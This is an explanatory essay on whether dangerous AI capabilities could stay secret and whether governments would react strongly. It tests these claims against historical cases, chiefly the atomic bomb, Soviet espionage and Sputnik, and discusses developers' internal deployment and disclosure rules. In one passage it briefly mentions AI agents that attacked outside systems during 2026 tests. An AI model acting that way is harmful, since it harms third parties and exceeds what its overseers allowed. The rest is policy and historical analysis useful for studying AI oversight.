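# Whether dangerous AI capabilities could be kept secret, and how governments would react to them

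## What the two claims say and how past cases can test them

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, look for security flaws in it and work on open problems in mathematics. The companies that build them expect later systems to do research with little human help. These abilities can be dangerous because a system that finds flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. People who discuss such capabilities often make two predictions. The first is that nobody could keep a dangerous AI capability, or an AI that makes scientific discoveries on its own, secret for long. The second is that its appearance would provoke strong national and international reactions. Together the predictions are reassuring, because if both are right, the world would get a warning and act on it.

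Either prediction can be true without the other. A capability might become public within days and draw only a few worried speeches. Or a government might hide one for fifteen years until a defector reveals it, which could then prompt many new laws and treaties. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the US government's ability to detect an AI threat and its ability to respond separately, and found gaps in both. In one of their scenarios, employees of an AI company are alarmed by what its new system can do but do not know whom in government to tell.

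The two claims also affect each other, because a developer who expects a strong reaction to a dangerous capability has a reason to hide it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggested that American companies may now be wary of showing their best work. That is a journalist's guess about motives. States face a similar choice. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes a trade-off in peacetime military competition: revealing a secret capability brings political advantage, while hiding it protects its usefulness in war. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and it is uncertain whether the adversary can counter it. States would seem more likely to hide an AI system that finds unknown software flaws, since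 a defender who hears of a flaw can repair it.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power developers use to train or run a model. They count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, and often convert it into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to compare data centres. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a computer or the internet to carry out multi-step tasks.

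Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the company that builds them, and that some may only ever be used there. It is therefore normal for a frontier model to be hidden from the public for a time, even when nobody intends to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public and policymakers have limited information about how developers build and test most advanced models, and the least about those deployed internally.

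### Secret from whom, and in what respect

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) proposed measuring government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learned it. This approach suits AI rather well. It refined a distinction between deep and shallow secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. Outsiders don't know that a deep secret exists, while they know that a shallow one exists but not what it is. Pozen objected that a state secret is rarely kept from only one person or group. The same programme can be a deep secret to voters, a shallow one to a parliamentary committee and no secret at all to a foreign spy service.

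He also gives a reason to consider who knows a secret, as well as how many people know it. Suppose the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is fairly safe among intelligence officers, who share a training and an outlook. But if a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of the plan, it may not go ahead, because their main duty is to enforce the law.

The groups that matter for AI are the public, the legislature, the executive government of the developer's own country, rival states and rival firms. They may not learn about a dangerous capability in the order a democracy would prefer. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means in that piece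 an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Under current disclosure rules, a regulator may also know about a model that voters have heard nothing about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes public reporting, such as the system cards in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, from the non-public reports that regulators receive under laws such as California's SB 53.

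Developers can also hide different things. A developer can hide the whole project, so that outsiders do not know the work is going on. It can work openly but hide what the product can do. Or it can announce the capability but hide the method, so that nobody else can reproduce it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* described an OpenAI model capable of winning a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The public knew of the achievement, but OpenAI would not release the model for months.

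Pozen warns that the depth of a secret depends on how generally one describes it, and that hardly any secret is deep if described generally enough. It is public knowledge that AI companies are training models they have not released, but few people know what a particular model can do. Much of the case for the first claim concerns the project, and outsiders can know about a project without knowing about a capability it has developed.

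### Why concealment looks hard, and the doubts

The most familiar reason to expect leaks is the number of people involved. Each additional insider might talk, on purpose or by accident, and adds to the messages that outsiders could intercept. But AI systems may take over much of the work, and the forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that fewer people would then need to know.

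Frontier AI also needs a great deal of hardware. An answer in the forum discussion *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* argues that a government cannot spend a trillion dollars or build giant data centres without anybody noticing. But a building reveals little about what the computers inside it are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also does not rule out a secret site with the power of 100,000 H100s, though it considers one difficult to hide.

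Spies may also discover a secret AI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, predicts that states, for their own security, will watch anyone who might build an AI far beyond human ability. The commentary acknowledges that they could still miss a secret project. A spy service that does find one has little reason to tell the public, so espionage supports the first claim for rival states but hardly at all for citizens.

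Commercial gain is the reason AI researchers seem most divided about. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could speed up AI research. Financial pressure to release such systems came up in ten interviews. Companies have to show investors growing revenue, and one startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because holding a model back is expensive. But in twelve interviews, researchers said a release would help competitors, and in ten they said scarce compute might be worth more inside the company than in serving customers. One reckoned $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company can also sell a weaker version and keep the full one for itself.

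Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The sample is small and not random (182 people received an invitation), and the researchers generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, though not necessarily from government. The result is evidence only about expectations, but it counts against the idea that the market alone would make every capability public.

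Lastly, a powerful capability ought to have visible effects, such as computer systems failing or a run of surprising proofs. But the holder decides whether to use it and on what, and ordinary internal use attracts little notice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most duties to disclose begin only when a company releases a system externally. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that an absence of announcements "should not provide comfort", because other countries would try to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage.

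On balance, these are stronger reasons to doubt that a large project could be hidden for a decade than that a capability could be hidden for a few months. Which of the two matters depends on how fast the holder can put the capability to use.

### What to ask of each case

Concealment time is the time between a capability or event existing and a given group of outsiders learning of it. If E is the date on which the capability first exists, and L(g) the date on which group g learns of it, then the concealment time for that group is

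C(g) = L(g) − E.

Every case therefore has several concealment times. AI Futures Project guesses that frontier AI capabilities typically exist for roughly three to nine months before being announced to the general public.

The starting date E is hard to set for AI. A bomb can be dated from its first explosion, but a trained model may have an ability for weeks before anybody, including the developer, thinks to test for it. Where the evidence gives both the date the model gained the ability and the date the developer discovered it, concealment in the ordinary sense begins on the date of discovery.

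A secret can end by disclosure, when the holder announces it; by leak, when an insider or an accident reveals it; or by detection, when an outsider discovers it. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a company may disclose a secret only because it has leaked to a newspaper that is about to publish it.

Reactions come at four levels, in rising order:

- alarm: statements and meetings
- domestic measures: money, agencies, orders
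- binding rules: laws
- international agreement

A higher level is harder to reach but not always more effective, since a large budget can change more than a vague treaty. In the summer of 2026, American policy moved near the bottom of the scale. The export controls of June were a domestic measure. In July another edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that senior officials were debating protocols for companies to follow before releasing their most powerful models, and in August Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) described a framework that reportedly included a 30-day review. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, produced reactions at every level. Generous and colleagues list civil defence, a great expansion of spending on science and arms, and agreements on arms control and non-proliferation that even rival powers helped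 to maintain.

The questions for each case are who knew, how long each group of outsiders went without knowing, how they found out, and what governments had done after a week, a year and a decade. Looking at only one date would be misleading, because alarm comes within days and may fade without lasting effect, while laws and treaties take years.

The claims also need a standard, because "hard to keep secret" and "strong reaction" are vague enough to fit almost any case. A reasonable standard is that the first claim fails for a group that learned the secret too late to influence what happened, even if the delay was short. The second fails if governments took no action beyond expressing alarm.

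### Secrets that never came out

Historical cases are seriously flawed as evidence for the first claim because they omit the secrets that people kept successfully. Suppose that governments and companies ran twenty secret projects and that eight came to light. A historian would list only those eight, and the list would be the same if the true total were eight or eighty, so it cannot show how often concealment works. Outsiders also cannot easily look for the missing cases, since according to Pozen, nothing prompts the target of a deep secret to start searching.

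The average concealment time across known cases is also likely to be too short, because it leaves out programmes that are still secret. A list made today would include a programme that began in 2010 and became public two years later, but not one that began the same year and will stay secret until 2040.

Strong government reactions are easier to remember than weak ones because they leave behind laws, agencies and anniversaries. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, is remembered as a technological shock partly because of what the United States did afterwards. This distortion and the one affecting secrecy both favour the reassuring answer, that secrets come out and governments respond strongly, so cases that contradict it are worth more than cases that fit it. A dozen exposed secrets establish much less than one programme that stayed hidden for many years, which proves that such hiding is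 possible even if the record is missing other cases. Similarly, one grave revelation that governments did little about proves that a strong reaction is not automatic.

Eight cases are varied enough for this limited test. The atomic bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme were state projects that their holders worked hard to hide. Sputnik was impossible to overlook once it was in orbit, so it bears mostly on the second claim. The fourth case, which covers genetic engineering, cloning and gene-edited babies, involves scientists outside the weapons establishments. The fifth covers ChatGPT and DeepSeek, chatbots that anyone could try. The remaining three date from 2026 and are closest to the capabilities the claims are about: Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests, and mathematical discoveries by models that their developers had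 not released.

We cannot use these eight cases to estimate the probability that the next dangerous capability will become known or that governments will act on it, because they are well-documented cases, not a random sample. They are also not independent, since officials who faced the later events remembered the earlier ones. Most of the older secrets belonged to states, whereas the leading AI systems are now built by private companies, which have investors to satisfy and staff who can leave for a competitor. Less than a decade has passed since the events of 2026, so we cannot yet say whether the reactions to them will last.

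## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Within months, many physicists in several countries had realised that this process, called fission, might power a bomb. The idea of an atomic bomb was therefore never a secret, but from 1940 the United States tried to hide its work on one.

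Physicists who had fled Europe made the first attempt at secrecy in 1939, when they proposed that nobody publish papers on fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Their American colleagues declined at first, but the outbreak of war changed many minds, and in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that got most of them to withhold such papers. The work was still small. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, records that the government first transferred money for it in February 1940, and that the sum was $6,000. On 9 October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan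 Project* (2018). The Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

### How the Army hid the project at home

At its peak the Manhattan Project directly employed more than 125,000 people, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, and it cost about $2 billion during the war. Counting everyone who worked on it at any point, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the total at over 500,000 in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and the historian Alexandra Levy puts it at more than 600,000 in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. By the end of the war 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Another 50,000 lived at Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, the alternative fuel. The weapon's designers worked at the Los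 Alamos laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

Nobody could hide building sites of this size, so the security officers tried to keep people from learning what the sites were for. Their main method was compartmentalisation, which meant giving each employee only the classified information his job required. Managers divided up blueprints so that no one person could see the overall plan, told suppliers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials over several firms. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false account of what they were producing. Most employees therefore had very little to give away, so a formula that predicts leaks from the number of insiders should count only the people who understood the purpose of the work.

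The policy slowed the work, though by how much is uncertain. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had opposed it throughout, told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said that people in different compartments had each held half of an important insight. Nobody can test his figure, but other scientists also objected. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, and James Franck complained of wasted talent and lost time, though he conceded that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy.

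The press cooperated voluntarily. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, heavy water or a list of other substances. The New York Review of Science Fiction (2017) counts 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every American radio station among the recipients. Groves had hesitated, fearing that the request might do more harm than good, and thousands of journalists did learn from it which words were sensitive. His censors also learned that too much silence attracts attention. Because the people the Army displaced near Hanford were already in court, the censors let local newspapers report that it was buying land, but not why.

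Classified information still reached unauthorised people in over 1,500 cases, according to the project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarises. Most of these leaks were accidents. Investigators looked into clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The worst press leak was a *Cleveland Press* story by John Raper, who came across Los Alamos about a year and a half before Hiroshima. He gave the town's name and location, identified Oppenheimer as its head and hinted at work on explosives, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship* (2018).

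These fragments did not expose the project to the public, because they meant little to readers who did not know about fission bombs. In Pozen's terms, the project was a shallow secret to its neighbours, who could see that the Army was hiding something, and a deep secret to most other Americans.

Groves applied the same rules to Congress. Until 1944 he used money that Congress had already voted for the War Department, so he did not have to explain what it was for. Then the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt agreed to tell the congressional leaders. On 18 February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. These seven of the 531 members of Congress got the money approved without telling the others its purpose.

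Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House committee that approves spending, had heard rumours of waste and wanted to inspect the project. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memorandum that he had persuaded Engel to drop the idea "at least for the time being". In a closed session, Patterson had also asked a House subcommittee for more money, telling its members that the project was "of the most secret character". Engel finally toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues in May 1945, and they were satisfied that the Army had spent the money well.

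Even Harry Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, was not told about the atomic bomb while he held that office, although Roosevelt had briefed Henry Wallace, the vice president in 1941. Stimson first mentioned it to Truman on the evening of 12 April, after Roosevelt died and Truman became president, and briefed him fully on 25 April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written for that briefing, gives an estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT for the force of each bomb. The first one fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, a little over three months after the briefing.

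### What the Soviet Union knew

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. The result was important, but American physicists did not respond to it. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

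The scientists' own censorship had given Flerov the clue, because nearly all of them had stopped publishing on one subject at about the same time. Silence from only a few would have meant little. Igor Golovin, who worked with the leading Soviet bomb physicist, Igor Kurchatov, later said that the "complete lack of any American response" to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's site, quotes the remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

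Flerov was probably not the first to warn Moscow. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to the published summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, both scientists and spies prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Flerov's case shows that an outsider could detect the project from public evidence alone, but the Soviet government also had intelligence reports.

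Soviet agents got into several parts of the project. American counterintelligence officers broke up spying at the Berkeley radiation laboratory in 1943 and at the Chicago laboratory in 1944, but they missed the most important agents, who were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain and came to America with a team of British scientists. Theodore Hall was an American physicist who offered to help Soviet intelligence in New York in the autumn of 1944, around his nineteenth birthday. According to The Nation, Hall feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had the same worry, but he took it to Roosevelt and urged him to tell the Soviets about the project. The FBI put Bohr under surveillance.

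Both men passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. Having two sources helped the Soviets because it made the design less likely to be an American trick. The National Counterintelligence Center dates Fuchs's deliveries from June 1945, but this seems too late, since a Soviet cable of 10 April 1945 already discusses his data on separating uranium. In total, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material on the bomb. Stalin was hardly surprised when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference, on 24 July 1945, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

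Groves's priorities help explain the failure. He told Congress after the war that his security system had mainly aimed to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty. He also feared that Congress would cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending. Compartments, censorship and closed hearings worked well against newspapers and politicians, but they offered little protection against a disloyal physicist whose job required knowing the design.

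Historians disagree about how much time the stolen information saved the Soviet Union. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, estimates a year or two. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two or three years. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". Some saving seems likely, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but the estimates rest on historians' judgement of what Soviet physicists would otherwise have done. The historians agree that the Soviet Union had the physicists to build a bomb without the stolen information.

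How long the bomb stayed secret depends heavily on when one starts counting. Counted from Roosevelt's instruction of October 1941, the first leaders of Congress learned of it after two years and four months, Truman after three and a half years, and the public after three years and ten months. Soviet intelligence knew from the start. But the capability itself dates from the first test explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the public learned of it only three weeks later. By then the government had already used the bomb on a city, before any voter could object. Judged by whether people learned in time to influence events, the claim that such things cannot stay secret is false here for the public and nearly all of Congress, but true for the Soviet Union, the main rival.

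The spying also shows how long a smaller secret can last. American and British codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950. The same cables exposed Hall, but he admitted nothing, and the government could not prosecute him without revealing that it could read the cables. The public learned of his spying only in 1995, about fifty years after it happened.

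### The reaction at home

The Army published Smyth's report on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Smyth, a physicist, described how the project had been organised and which methods of making bomb fuel had worked. Physics Today called its release a first step in satisfying public curiosity. Groves also wanted an official account to show tens of thousands of former employees, who were about to start talking, what they could say. The report left out the most sensitive engineering, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems and filled many of the gaps with information from their spies. In November Groves appointed a committee of scientists, including Oppenheimer, to advise on what else the government could release.

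Congress then spent most of a year arguing about who should control the new weapon. The War Department backed a bill that would have kept a large role for the armed forces, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control instead. In February 1946, while Congress was debating McMahon's bill, the Canadian government revealed that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada. One of the agents turned out to be Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project there. The news strengthened the case for secrecy, and Congress made the bill's restrictions on information much stricter.

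Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. It put bombs, materials and plants under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also made information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the country could be sentenced to death. The rules on sharing information excluded even Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Most members of Congress had known nothing about the bomb when Congress voted money for it, and Congress now set up a permanent joint committee to oversee the work.

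This was a binding rule, near the top of the scale of reactions, and Congress passed it quickly. But the law mostly protected an American monopoly and did nothing to stop another country from building a bomb with its own scientists.

### Why international control failed

Governments tried to reach an agreement on atomic weapons. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of them, as Truman recalled in a 1949 statement (Truman Library). They proposed a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the council.

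Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, then chaired a committee on what the American government should propose. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired its group of advisers, and many of the ideas came from Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department published on 28 March 1946, started from the fact that the same mines, plants and reactors can be used to produce either power or bombs. It argued that inspectors who only visited national programmes would therefore have to judge intentions, and that each government would have a motive to deceive them.

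The report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb fuel, while countries kept harmless activities such as medical research. Any government caught enriching uranium would then be in breach, whatever reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own. The report did not say how to punish a violator.

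Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country should be able to veto it. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto any substantive decision, which protected them from being outvoted. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

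Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the bomb and destroy all existing weapons within three months of it taking effect. Work on controls would follow, and the veto would stay.

The two sides could not agree on the order of steps because each plan left one of them exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and a body with a pro-American majority would have decided when to move to the next stage. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its atomic weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and neither acted as though it expected an agreement. The American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in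 July, during the negotiations, and Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima.

At the end of December Baruch forced a vote. Ten members supported the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The result meant little, because the plan needed Soviet consent and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

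Historians still disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Baruch's demand to remove the veto over punishments made refusal easy, and wartime secrecy made agreement harder, since the Soviets knew that their ally had tried to keep the bomb from them. But dropping the demand would probably not have been enough, because Stalin's programme was already well under way by the time Baruch spoke, and any reliable agreement would have required inspections that exposed it.

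### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The Soviets wanted to keep the test secret because, as Burr explains, they did not want to give the United States an incentive to speed up its own weapons work.

The Soviets did not know that the Americans had a way of detecting a test. An atomic explosion in the open air throws radioactive particles into the atmosphere, and the wind carries them thousands of miles. In September 1947 the Air Force was assigned to look for these particles, but its interim network was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949. According to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive, the network was ready two years before the earliest date anyone expected a test.

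On 3 September, five days after the explosion, a WB-29 weather plane carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactive traces on the filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so nobody could be certain at first. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with volcanic activity and gases from the American plant at Hanford. According to *Foreign Policy*, the report gave Truman the first signs of a Soviet test.

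Scientists then ruled out the alternatives. More aircraft collected samples, and the British sent up their own planes after the Americans warned them that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland. The Navy found debris in rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Laboratories worked out from the mixture of radioactive elements that the material came from fission within the past month and that the bomb had used plutonium. Weather experts traced the winds backwards and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. A panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer agreed with the findings, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union.

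The Soviet test therefore stayed secret for 5 days before the Americans detected the first trace, 11 before the president was warned and 25 before the public knew. Truman did not say how the Americans had found out. According to Burr, the Soviet government was probably stunned. It would not admit to a weapons test and tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947.

The Soviet Union had hidden its progress before the test far better. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, with mid-1950 a remote possibility. The agency's analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and eleven days after Hillenkoetter had reported radioactive air to the president. Their date was almost four years too late. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says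 nearly three, which does not fit the 1953 forecast. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which makes sense only if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date he had thought possible.

Soviet security was extremely tight, but the CIA also neglected evidence it had. Its agents had learned that a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany was making a form of calcium used in refining uranium, but the office responsible for forecasts did not take this into account. The analysts also did not know how much the Soviets had stolen. During the war, American intelligence had made the opposite mistake and overestimated Germany's progress. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that fears of a German bomb persisted until an Allied mission dispelled them in 1944. Secrecy made it hard to tell a rival who was close to a bomb from one who was not. The Soviet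 explosion was much easier to identify because it left physical evidence outside the country, but by then the Soviet Union already had the weapon.

### The hydrogen bomb

Truman repeated his call for international control in the announcement, but the government had turned its attention to a larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and could in principle be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, though nobody yet knew how to build one.

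The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb. On 30 October 1949 they advised against a crash programme. They thought atomic bombs were sufficient to deter a Soviet attack, and a majority warned that a bomb with no limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide. Two members suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Supporters of the bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, answered that the Soviets would build it whatever America did, and that being second would be intolerable. The main question was whether American restraint would influence Stalin, and after three years of deadlock at the UN there was little evidence that it would.

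The debate over the hydrogen bomb was meant to stay secret, but Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned the weapon on television on 1 November 1949, and newspapers soon reported it. On 31 January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman said publicly that he had directed the commission to continue work on the bomb. British police arrested Fuchs two days later. The arrest convinced many Americans that the race was already close, but it came too late to explain Truman's decision.

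Truman also ordered a review of national strategy. The resulting report, NSC 68 of April 1950, called for a huge increase in military spending, which Truman accepted after North Korea invaded South Korea that June. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb helped prompt the report and also made Stalin more willing to support the invasion. The first American hydrogen device exploded on 1 November 1952 with a force of more than 10 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the first atomic bomb, according to Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*.

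Governments reacted strongly to the bomb, but mostly in ways that made the world more dangerous. They could pass laws and pay for weapons on their own, but an agreement required the consent of a rival they suspected of cheating. The United States had a domestic law within a year of Hiroshima, and within five years it was racing to build a far more powerful bomb. It did not sign a treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until August 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. By comparison, a treaty on outer space came ten years after the first satellite.

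## Sputnik, 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch was hardly a secret, since Soviet scientists had been promising a satellite for more than two years. Yet in 2025 commentators compared the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Sputnik, as another surprise from a rival.

### What outsiders knew before the launch

The United States and the Soviet Union both planned satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced the American plan on 29 July 1955. Four days later Leonid Sedov, a Soviet scientist, told about 50 journalists in Copenhagen that a satellite would be possible within two years, according to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. Sputnik launched two years and two months after he spoke.

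Each side used the other's announcements to argue for its own programme. In April 1955 a Moscow newspaper reported that the Soviet Union had a commission on space travel. The commission had no power to build anything, but American officials cited it the next month when they proposed a satellite. After the White House announcement, Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, sent Soviet leaders a folder of translated American press cuttings. The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered* recounts that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved a satellite on 8 August. In 1956 Korolev received a garbled report that an American missile test had been a failed satellite launch. His large scientific satellite was behind schedule, so he decided to launch a simple ball first.

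In the summer of 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio*, which had a circulation of about 200,000, told radio amateurs that Sputnik would transmit at about 20 and 40 megahertz. On 2 June the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the Soviets had finished the rockets and instruments. Few people outside the Soviet Union prepared. British observers expected an American satellite first, on another frequency, although the Royal Society had received official notice of the Soviet frequencies in August.

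American officials had also been told how a satellite would be likely to affect public opinion. NSC 5520, the May 1955 policy paper that proposed the American satellite, predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to launch one. It added that people would connect a satellite with long-range missiles, and that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' resolve to resist communism. The paper is attached to the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), along with a letter in which Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to President Dwight Eisenhower, called the satellite effort a race the country must not lose. Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over an Army rocket that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard promised better science and kept the project separate from secret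 missile work.

According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the intelligence historian Vince Houghton suggests in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that such accounts sometimes serve to protect the agency. The CIA also acknowledged in a 1958 review that its analysts had estimated what the Soviets could do but had never predicted that they would do it. A report of 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, gave the impression that a launch was not close. But the policy paper and the newspaper stories, which are independent of the CIA's later accounts, show that officials had ample general warning.

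The Soviets hid the date, the rocket and the people who built it. Korolev's identity remained secret, and he wrote about space in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, under a false name. The launch stayed hidden for about three hours, from takeoff at about 10:30 p.m. Moscow time until Radio Moscow announced the satellite at 1:22 the next morning. By then, NASA notes, the satellite had passed over the United States twice without anyone noticing.

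### Why the alarm grew anyway

Before Sputnik, the Soviets had announced a more dangerous technology, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Their R-7 flew 6,500 kilometres on 21 August 1957, and within a week the official news agency reported that Soviet missiles could now reach any part of the world. Siddiqi writes that the American public and press paid little attention, and that those who did notice mostly dismissed the claim.

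A modified R-7 rocket carried Sputnik, so the launch confirmed the August claim. Anyone with a shortwave radio could hear the satellite. Korolev had insisted that even the most dilapidated receiver should pick it up. Some people also saw a light cross the evening sky, but this was probably the spent rocket, since the satellite was too small to see with the naked eye.

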